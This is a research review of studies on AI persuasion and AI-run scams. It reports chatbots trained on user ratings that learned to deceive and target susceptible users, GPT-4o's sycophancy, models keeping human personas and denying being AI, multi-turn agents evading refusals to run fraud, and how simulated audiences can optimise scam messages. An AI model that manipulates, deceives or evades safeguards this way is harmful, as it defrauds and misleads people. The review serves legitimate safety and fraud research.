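A much larger trial found no detectable advantage for a chatbot over a single message. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports on 915 American adults who had never been screened for bowel cancer. A single AI-written message and a chatbot trained in a counselling style each raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, although people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. The conversation may have had little to add because the message was already tailored to the reader's demographic group, and most people may have few objections to a simple test.

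In the 2025 political experiments, by contrast, conversation was clearly more persuasive than a short fixed message. Feedback may help more on political questions because people have more objections to answer, or the conversations may have been more persuasive only because they contained more material.

Pooling earlier studies doesn't resolve the conflict. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) examined how persuasive AI was relative to human communicators, and found no significant difference between eight results from single messages and four from conversations. That is too few results to detect a modest difference, and the human communicators could also adapt in conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) offers a closer comparison between conversation and fixed text. Participants either discussed a dilemma with a chatbot or read a fixed AI-written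 text covering overlapping considerations. But the chatbot was not allowed to recommend anything, so the study tested the influence of conversation without an attempt to persuade.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. With one group, the model would see each reply before writing the next message, while with the other it would write the whole series in advance. The researchers would need to tell the second group to expect a series of messages rather than a conversation. Otherwise people would be annoyed when their questions went unanswered, and the experiment would measure that annoyance along with the value of feedback.

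If results vary as much as they did in the 2026 political experiments, detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 1,700 conversations per group, and detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 7,000. Samples of this size are also manageable, since the 2025 experiments had more than 76,000 participants.

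## Training on simulated audiences and on user ratings

Most operators could not recruit thousands of people before contacting their first target, but they can run the loop on a simulated audience, in which language models stand in for the eventual recipients. The operator describes imaginary people, has a model respond as each would, and uses the responses to select messages or to train the system that writes them. Dezfouli and colleagues did something similar with their imitation player, but they first had to record hundreds of real people, whereas a language model can play a customer or a voter without any new data.

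Training against a simulated audience takes far less time than collecting responses from real people. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 8,000 hours of human conversation to train a reward model on real changes of opinion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained each model against a simulated audience in one or two hours on a single graphics processor. But the time saved is of little use if simulated people respond differently from real ones. In the two-option game, adversaries designed for the wrong kind of chooser lost most of their effect.

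### Winning over simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters, each with a short biography, who commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to imitate whichever pitch most of the characters preferred. They also trained a second version to predict the characters' comments, which included reasons for each choice that real customers seldom give.

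The trained models then competed against their original versions on new products, candidates and stories. A model that had not improved would win 50% of the choices. After training on the comments, Llama won 55.9% of simulated sales, 54.9% of votes and 52.4% of likes. Qwen won 50.5% of sales, 53.0% of votes and 57.5% of likes.

The instructions for every task required the model to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o, as judge, flagged outputs that broke this rule or raised other concerns. The table shows the share of outputs it flagged before and after training on the comments.

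| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Adding figures to a campaign speech | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in a speech | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Adding figures to a news post | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

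The rate rose in nine of the ten comparisons. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the listing did not mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. A simulated customer sees only the pitch and cannot check it, so the model is not penalised for inventing details that make the product sound better. El and Zou suggest that real users might weaken this effect, because they can draw on other knowledge and punish fabrication.

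The evidence for a trade-off between success and honesty is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Some of the large percentage increases also start from very low rates. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, and three runs of the judge on the original model differed by up to eight pitches. The increase is clearer in Qwen's news posts, where about 49 of 1,024 contained added figures after training, compared with 17 before.

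El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to win, in most cases by slightly more than before. Misrepresentation and populist language rose by nearly a fifth on average, but added figures in speeches did not change overall and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Optimising for an audience can therefore produce deception that nobody asked for, but the amount depends on the audience and the task.

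### Whether the gains carry over to people

To test their method on people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama model and one by the version trained on comments. They asked which description would make the participant more likely to buy the product. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulation had predicted 55.9%.

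This is the most direct evidence that training on a simulated audience can work on real people. The close match is partly luck, since the margin of error runs from about 53% to 59% even if every choice is independent, and it is probably wider because each person made about 25 choices. The participants spent no money, and El and Zou did not test the speeches or posts on people. Comparing the model with one trained on randomly picked pitches would show how much of the gain came from the simulated customers' preferences and how much from the extra training itself.

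A system trained against one listener might learn only that listener's quirks. Cheng and You (2025) checked for this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* by training a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to persuade one simulated listener and then testing it on two others. Each listener rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after three rounds of argument.

| Simulated listener | Shift before training | Shift after training |
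|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training made the small model more persuasive with all three listeners, though only slightly with Qwen. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Before any training, the same model moved Mistral's rating six times as far as Llama's, so an operator who tested scripts only on Mistral might greatly overestimate how persuasive they are. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read conversations between other models and judge whether the listener's changes of opinion were reasonable. They did not test whether the trained model could persuade people.

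Their results also suggest that conversation persuades more than single messages. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, moved the Llama listener by 1.27 points over three rounds and 0.23 in one. But three rounds also leave room for more arguments, which may explain the difference, as in the comparisons between chatbots and short texts.

### How closely models match people

An operator choosing between messages needs the simulated audience to rank them roughly as people would. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 391 people in Britain. Each person used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements on three topics, such as universal basic income. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic, rated their agreement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models each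 simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and initial opinion.

Five of the six models showed no systematic bias in the final opinions they predicted. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and the predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points. The simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and tended towards neutral positions. None of the models could predict which comments people would find convincing. Part of the reason may be that people disagreed widely, with some ranking a comment first and others ranking it last.

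Simulation also failed when the models had to guess people's initial opinions, and demographic and personality details did not consistently help. A fraudster writing to strangers would have this problem, but one already in conversation with a target could use what the target had said. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models reproduced the opinions of broad demographic groups but misjudged particular subgroups and topics. That could matter if the people most likely to fall for a scam are unusual.

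Even a poor simulation may be worth using because it is nearly free. If an operator picks the message that the simulated audience likes best, the expected gain in the real response rate is

expected gain ≈ σ × ρ × E[max of k standard normals]

where σ is again the standard deviation of the true response rates and ρ is the correlation between simulated scores and true rates. In the charity example, σ was 0.2 percentage points. With a correlation of only 0.3, choosing the best of a hundred appeals by simulation would raise the giving rate by 0.2 × 0.3 × 2.51, or about 0.15 points. Testing ten appeals on 5,000 real people gained 0.13. If the correlation is zero, the simulation gains nothing, however many appeals it compares.

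Nobody has established a typical value for this correlation. The results of Pohl and colleagues suggest it is low for arguments about politics and health. El and Zou's results suggest that simulated and real shoppers share some tastes in product descriptions. An operator could use the simulation only to discard weak messages, then test the rest on people. Meta's poor predictions for its promotional emails are a reason to keep the test on people.

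### Simulating different kinds of listener

One way to improve a simulation is to specify how each person weighs evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with a formula from behavioural economics. For a court deciding whether a defendant is guilty, it is

odds of guilt after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

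where the strength of the evidence is how much likelier it would be if the defendant were guilty than if innocent. A perfectly rational court has α and β equal to 1. If β is below 1, the court reacts too weakly to evidence, and if α is below 1, it gives too little weight to what it believed before.

The researchers compared simulated verdicts with real ones from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published records run from 1674 to 1913. Seven models matched between 55% and 80% of the real verdicts when given the formula with numbers fitted to each court session. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 80%, compared with 71% when given only a description of the judge's character. The two Llama models did slightly worse with the formula than with the description.

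These rates probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers fitted the numbers to verdicts from the same sessions. How informative the rates are also depends on how often courts convicted defendants. If they convicted 75%, a rule that always guessed "guilty" would match 75% of verdicts. Courts that decided cases within minutes or hours, long ago, are also a weak guide to how people respond to messages today.

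Cheng and colleagues also trained three small models to act as the prosecution and change the simulated court's belief. Training against courts that weighed evidence in different ways produced 2.5% to 12% more change than training only against rational ones. On courts with α and β fitted to the historical records, two of the models gained much more, but the third did slightly worse. A varied audience can therefore keep a system from depending on one kind of listener. However, GPT-5 mini played every court during training, so the system could still have learned patterns specific to that model.

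### Reusing ratings that others have collected

Operators can also train on published data instead of recruiting people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records how much readers' agreement with a claim changed after they read an argument for it. The researchers trained a small Llama model in three stages and tested the results on 835 Americans, who read texts on ten political issues.

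The first stage used conspiracy websites, mainly to stop the model from refusing persuasive tasks. In the second, the model learned to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's dataset, whether or not they had persuaded readers. Only the third stage used the readers' responses, by training the model to favour the arguments that had changed opinions more.

Imitation increased the model's effect on opinion by 0.30 standard deviations over the first stage. Training on the responses added 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Both stages used the same arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn from the responses.

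Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite, that a reward model helped and imitation barely did. They had far more data, and they used the reward model to choose each reply instead of changing the chatbot's weights. In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, even GPT-4's texts persuaded people no more than neutral ones did. That conflicts with much other research, so the test may have missed real differences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a training loop will work just because it uses human responses.

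### Manipulation learned from user ratings

Companies that run chatbots get free feedback when users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what might happen if a company trained a chatbot to maximise these ratings. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, and used other models to simulate the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users and received ratings. The researchers trained it to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the new version.

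Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking system failed, it told users that their booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions. Nobody instructed it to do any of this, but the simulated users gave higher ratings when it did.

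The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage only them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings, because encouraging everyone would put off the 98% and encouraging nobody would lose the approval of the 2%. The susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it still learned to target them in a version without that hint.

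Common safeguards did not reliably help:

- Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, with little effect on the harmful behaviour.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead.
- Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and none at all for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users.

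The experiment shows what training can do when ratings are exploitable, but not how many people would give such ratings. The researchers designed some simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. This suggests that real people's ratings are exploitable too, at least when people can't easily check the facts.

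### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew because it flattered users. OpenAI said the model also fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. For this update, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

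Ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), listed better use of memory and fresher data among the other changes. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have made the model more flattering. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

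OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch GPT-4o's sycophancy, just as standard tests often missed the manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained in simulations. But OpenAI's account does not suggest that GPT-4o learned to single out susceptible users. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's remedy was to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the outcome signal.

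### When the operator chooses the objective

El and Zou told their models to be truthful, and Williams and colleagues tried to filter out harmful conversations. A fraudster can use the same training methods without such restraints and reward the model directly for obtaining payments or signs of trust.

For a fraudster, learning to find susceptible people would be the purpose of the training instead of a side effect. A company also needs its chatbot to please the other 98% of users, and so to behave well with them. A fraudster loses little when a sceptical person stops replying, as long as that person doesn't report the account. The fraudster could also simulate only people who are likely to pay.

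It is uncertain whether such training would work on real scam victims. None of these experiments compared them with simulated victims, and in the study by Pohl and colleagues, personality descriptions did little to make the simulated people more accurate. A fraudster could, however, correct the simulation with responses from real targets. El and Zou trained models small enough to run privately. When they tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

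## Experimental studies of AI-run scams

Phishing is the easiest AI-run scam to test on people, because a click gives a clear result within hours. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent one email with a link to each of 101 people recruited in and around universities. Of those sent a control email adapted from ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent an email by human experts. An AI system that looked up each recipient online and wrote a personal email also reached 54% when it worked alone, and 56% when a person could correct its work first.

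Each group had about 25 people, so one person changes the rate by four percentage points, and the margin of error on a rate of 54% is about 20 points in either direction. The test was large enough to show that the AI's emails did better than the spam, but not that they were as good as the experts'. The tasks also differed, because the experts wrote one invitation to join a research project, broad enough for everyone in their group, while the AI wrote to each person about that person's own work. The experts' well-chosen general email did about as well as the AI's personal ones with this audience. Heiding and colleagues expect it to do worse with a more varied audience, which is plausible.

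The AI system's designers built it to run campaigns in a loop. It recorded who clicked, and they write that it can analyse which approaches worked on which kinds of people and adjust later emails accordingly. The emails went out in batches of ten, but the designers' account of the experiment includes no step in which early clicks changed later emails. People wrote the system's instructions and refined them in internal tests before the experiment began. The 54% is therefore a result for personalised one-shot generation, and it does not show how much the feedback would have added.

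Feedback from so few recipients could hardly have helped. Suppose the system had tried five styles of email on ten people each, and the styles' true click rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. By the selection formula, picking the style with the highest observed click rate would have raised the click rate by less than 2 points on average. Confirming an improvement from 54% to 59% would take about 1,600 people per version. The signal was also unclear, because only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week, and some of the others may never have opened the email.

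The stronger finding is that AI made the emails cheaper to produce. In a trial with four targets, the researchers needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write the email by hand, while the AI did the same work for about four cents. In the group where a person could correct the AI, they changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by only a few words, with no measurable gain in clicks.

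The university's ethics board reviewed the study in advance. Participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that these would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. The links led to a harmless survey, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

### Interviews with people from scam compounds

A romance-baiting scam needs weeks of attention, unlike a phishing email, which needs only one quick decision from its target. Gressel and colleagues studied how much of that work AI already does and how much more it could do, in a paper published at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 people in other roles, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. They also interviewed five victims.

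The insiders said that junior workers make contact and build trust, then hand the target to senior staff, who take the money. Early on, workers screen targets based on what they say about their job, family and investment experience. This screening is a closed loop run by people, but it selects targets rather than messages, so a compound can use it to raise its income even if its scripts never improve.

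From late 2024, the researchers asked about AI in more detail. All 34 insiders interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. Drafting replies creates a conversation loop that passes through a worker, with the model processing the target's messages and suggesting what to send next. Fewer than 35% described more automated uses, such as one worker using a model to keep up several conversations at once. Nobody reported AI running the whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage, alone.

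Gressel and colleagues nevertheless expect the work to be fully automated, because it is text-based and repetitive and syndicates employ their own AI specialists. But the insiders considered the final stage too important to leave to software, since a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation.

The interviews are good evidence of what workers do but weaker evidence of what makes money. One AI specialist said that language models saved time and made the scripts more convincing, but this is the opinion of someone whose job depends on using them. The researchers found the 145 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample is not random. For safety, they spoke only to people who were out of physical danger and mentally stable enough to take part, and they took notes instead of recording.

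### A week of messages from an AI and a person

Gressel and colleagues compared AI with people at building trust by having volunteers exchange text messages with two strangers for seven days. One stranger was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed that both were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each stranger had an invented or adapted personal profile and a plan for each day, and kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform of a real scam.

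Of the 32 people who entered the main study, 22 finished it. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) to try its app, and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported more trust overall in the AI than in the human partner (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. It was not statistically significant on two of the four scales, reliability and trust in online communication.

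The difference in compliance is less certain than it appears from the percentages. Every participant received both requests, so only people who agreed to exactly one provide evidence of a difference. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six people agreed only to the AI's request and nobody agreed only to the human's, and an exact test for paired data gives p = 0.03. If any of the four refused the AI, p is at least 0.07. The requests also differed, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app.

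The AI's attentiveness may explain much of its advantage. Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several described it as a good listener. It could answer throughout the day and restart a conversation that had gone quiet. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who did the job as part of their regular duties. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues therefore think the human result understates what a scam compound can achieve, and it is unclear whether AI would have beaten experienced scammers.

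This study contains a conversation loop that lasted far longer than the nine-minute exchanges in the large experiments on political persuasion. The agent read each reply, kept summaries of earlier days and judged whether a silent participant would welcome another message. But as in the contest between AI and debaters, both sides could adapt, so the study does not show what either gained by adapting. One way to find out would be to compare the agent with and without its memory of previous days. If memory raised compliance from 36% to 46%, detecting the effect reliably would take about 390 people per group, each in conversation for a week.

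Some participants suspected during the week that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. One asked directly and believed the denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Another explanation is that people had noticed something odd but didn't act on it because they had nothing to lose.

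The setting made the task easier for both partners. Participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each stranger, so the study could not test the first contact, where most real targets drop out. A university had also introduced the strangers, which gave participants a reason to trust them that a wrong-number text does not. Gressel and colleagues argue that their participants were probably better at spotting deception than typical victims because they were used to digital technology. This is plausible, but the study cannot show whether it outweighs the advantages of the setting. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger, so the 46% figure does not predict how many people would lose money.

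An ethics board approved the deception because it judged that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging and that the study could not be done without deceiving participants. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, set up automatic alerts for worrying messages and had a person review the conversations twice a day. They could pause or end a conversation and refer the participant to counselling. Afterwards, they told everyone the truth and offered to delete their data. They report no distress, although one participant struggled to believe that a new friend had not been real.

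### Safety filters and questions about identity

Gressel and colleagues also tested three commercial safety filters on 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues, each covering a week. As described earlier, Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all the tax scams but no romance-baiting. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8% of the dialogues and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%, but every flag was a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's tool classed a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

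The three filters did not all fail for the same reason. OpenAI's and Google's tools also missed every tax scam, because their makers built them mainly to catch abusive language. Llama Guard can recognise fraud, but only when the wording is explicit. The test covered only the stages before anyone asks for money. The filters judged each message separately, so the test does not show whether a tool that read the whole conversation would have done better. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, because the researchers could not ethically send real victims' messages to outside companies. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism.

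A single phishing email is easier to judge than a message asking whether someone slept well, because the email contains its whole request and a reader who is looking for a trick has something to find. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious emails were, and it identified 97% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%.

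A target might instead ask whether they are talking to a machine. Gressel and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five versions of this question, 20 times per version. None of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from an AI. All three models are now old, and the result may not hold for their successors.

### Scams against simulated targets

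Other researchers have replaced the targets with software, which removes the risk to people and allows hundreds of conversations. In *ScamAgents*, Badhe (2025) built a system that divides a scam into smaller goals, remembers what the target has said and uses this to choose its next step. If the target hesitates, the system can return to an earlier goal or change its approach. Badhe tested it in text versions of five common phone scams, against scripted programs that behaved like compliant, sceptical or cautious people.

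The system completed all its goals in about 49% of conversations when it used Claude 3.7, 60% with GPT-4 and 69% with Llama 3 70B. These rates depend heavily on whether the model kept cooperating, since a conversation also counted as incomplete if the model refused to continue or lost track of the conversation. Badhe reports 20 conversations for each combination of scam and model, so the percentage for each combination should be a multiple of five, but most are not.

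In Badhe's comparison, the models refused 84% to 100% of single direct requests, but only 17% to 32% of runs within the full system. Planning over several turns thus helped to get past the models' safety training, but this does not show that it helped to persuade the target. Five people also rated transcripts for persuasiveness on a five-point scale, giving the AI's conversations an average of 3.6 and real scam calls 3.9. People who read a transcript knowing what to look for may judge the conversation differently from someone who answers the phone.

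In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether current commercial and open models would run a common marketplace fraud, in which a seller offers an item for free, collects a delivery fee and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller, with the same model playing the buyer. The buyers ranged from credulous through cautious to guarded. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer agreeing to pay in advance. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment, compared with a delivery fee of $35 or $70.

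The results varied greatly between models. Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 seldom refused, and only slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery. It collected an advance payment in 22% of the conversations in which it played the seller, compared with 65% for Sonnet, 75% for GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and 93% for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 133 conversations, the seller took the money even though it had noted in its reasoning that the exchange might be a scam. Squire argues that safety tests should therefore record what happens to the other party's money as well as how often a model refuses.

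The results with guarded buyers come closest to showing what a conversation loop can add. These buyers objected that they did not know who the seller was, and a smaller payment did not reassure them. Both models could read this objection. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 mostly repeated its terms and got paid in 3 of 30 conversations, while Kimi often answered with an invented identity and got paid in 19 of 30. Both models succeeded at least 83% of the time with the three less suspicious kinds of buyer, who needed little or no individual attention.

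This result is suggestive, but it does not measure the effect of feedback. Squire wrote the guarded buyer to accept exactly this kind of reassurance. A different model also played the buyer in each case, so Kimi's buyers may have been more gullible than Nemotron's. The buyers knew they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative, and Squire does not present the rates as estimates for real people. A fixed opening message with a name and number might have worked equally well on these buyers without feedback.

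Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, estimated the cost of having AI agents run romance scams in a synthetic online environment. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), they tested 19 models in 190 simulated runs. In 21 runs (11%), all using open models, the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details. Francis and colleagues found that the safety features of the leading commercial models worked and that very small models were not capable enough. Medium-sized open models were capable and complied, and they reduced the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour.

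The 11% is an average over models that refused, models that failed and models that could complete the task. A criminal would use only the last kind. If each model had ten runs and four models produced all 21 requests, those four would have succeeded about half the time. On the other hand, a request may not bring in any money. If an AI agent cost a tenth as much per target as a human scammer but persuaded only a tenth as many, the cost per victim would be the same.

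The estimate also conflicts with what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that trafficked labour was cheaper than AI. The two claims could both have been true when made, because the insiders were comparing workers with commercial models at 2024 and 2025 prices, whereas the new estimate is for open models at the end of 2026. Syndicates that already have buildings, guards and managers might still be slow to switch to AI.

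Francis and colleagues' finding about commercial models looks more reassuring than Squire's, but the two studies used different tasks. A romance scam that ends in a request for a bank transfer is easy to recognise. Squire's seller had an ordinary-looking job and was never told that the job was a scam. Commercial models' safeguards may therefore work well against obvious fraud but much less well against fraud that resembles normal business.

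### Why none of these studies tests a campaign loop

The table shows what each study put in the target's place and which kind of loop it tested.

| Study | Target | Recorded outcome | Loop tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people | Clicking a link | None |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 people | Installing an app | Conversation |
| Badhe | Scripted programs | Completing a series of goals | Conversation |
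| Squire | Language models | Agreeing to pay in advance | Conversation |
| Francis and colleagues | Synthetic environment | Asking for a bank transfer | Probably conversation |

None of these studies used the results from earlier targets to decide what later targets received. Heiding and colleagues had already built a system that recorded its results and could learn from them, so the obstacle to doing this is not mainly technical.

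The main obstacle is ethical. A campaign loop needs many targets, and confirming the five-point improvement in the phishing example would require deceiving more than 3,000 people, compared with 101 in the actual study. Consent cannot fully solve this, because people who know they will receive a scam will be more suspicious.

The risk would also change during the experiment. An ethics board can judge whether a planned week of friendly messages might hurt anyone, but if the system revises its messages to get more compliance, the board cannot know in advance what the last group will receive, except that it should be harder to resist. A loop that rewarded compliance alone might learn to single out lonely or confused participants, as the chatbot trained on simulated user ratings learned to target the 2% of users who were susceptible. Researchers would have to stop the experiment just as it began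 to show what such a system can do.

A successful experiment would also produce a tested scam and a record of which people it works on. Researchers already withhold less dangerous material. Heiding and colleagues withheld their final instructions to the AI. Gressel and colleagues withheld their agent's code and informed the major AI companies of their findings in August 2025. Squire published everything, arguing that the fraud is already well known and that no people took part.

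In a safer experiment, the system could ask a large panel of consenting adults to do something trivial, such as installing a harmless app, and revise its request after each batch. A person would approve every new version, and a random share of each batch would still receive the original request. This would measure how much the loop increases compliance with a stranger's request, but not how much it does so when the system is free to lie and the target could lose savings.

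## What has been seen in real scams and influence operations

AI companies' threat reports about accounts they have banned for misuse are the main public record of how criminals and propagandists use language models. A case counts as a closed loop only if there is evidence that people's responses changed what the operator did next, so collecting statistics is not enough.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven operations, two of them scams. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a Cambodian network, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes nine influence operations, along with espionage and surveillance. The table grades twelve cases from these reports. The companies did not use these grades.

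| Operation | Source | What responses changed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Date Bait", a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men | OpenAI | Messages, and probably the final demand | Conversation loop; campaign loop unclear |
| "False Witness", fake lawyers offering to recover scam losses | OpenAI | Messages | Conversation loop |
| Scam network in Poipet, Cambodia | OpenAI | Messages | Conversation loop |
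| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Anthropic | Messages | Conversation loop |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Anthropic | Messages | Conversation loop |
| Chinese harassment of dissidents | OpenAI | Complaints about a target's replies | Conversation loop; campaign loop unclear |
| Russian phishing of officials | Anthropic | Possibly the phishing instructions | Unclear |
| Chinese posts about American data centres | OpenAI | Unknown, though operators planned tests | Unclear |
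| Election platform for Malaysia | Anthropic | Nothing known | Unclear |
| Consulting offers to American officials | OpenAI | Nothing known | One-shot |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | Nothing known | One-shot |
| Batches of tweets in Kenya | Anthropic | Nothing known | One-shot |

Conversation loops are common in these cases, but none of the reports shows an operator completing a campaign loop.

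### Scams that adapt to each target

Date Bait came closest to a full sales operation. The scammers, very probably in Cambodia, bought social media advertisements for a fake dating club and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the target wanted, and sent him to Telegram. Staff using ChatGPT and automated software continued the conversation there. A "mentor" then pressed the target to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks.

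The scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each target with a "kill" value, which was the scammers' own estimate of how much to demand at the end. If they based this estimate on what the target had said and paid so far, the feedback affected the amount they demanded as well as the conversation.

Date Bait had much of what a campaign loop needs. The link to Telegram carried a tracking code, which could show where a target had come from, and the scammers tracked the performance of their lead generation, reception and supervision teams. They probably dropped some advertisements that brought in nobody, but OpenAI describes only the measurements and no decisions based on them.

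In the other two scams, much of the AI's work was translation. The False Witness scammers posed as American lawyers and most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English" or in a lawyer's style. A person may still decide what to say next in such a conversation loop, much as in the compounds whose workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed. The model lets that person reply to people whose language they don't speak, so the scam has many more potential victims even if it is no more persuasive.

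In the Syrian case, an operator who knew no Arabic, and whose aims matched those of Chinese state security, tried to recruit people who might have access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages' dialect, military vocabulary and fit with the target's psychology. This resembles testing on a simulated audience, except that the model played an adviser instead of the target.

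Anthropic linked the operators in the Iranian case to an exiled opposition movement. They had an AI agent copy an activist's style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know the account was AI-assisted. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. The contacts already trusted the activist, so the impersonator could skip the stage at which most strangers' messages fail.

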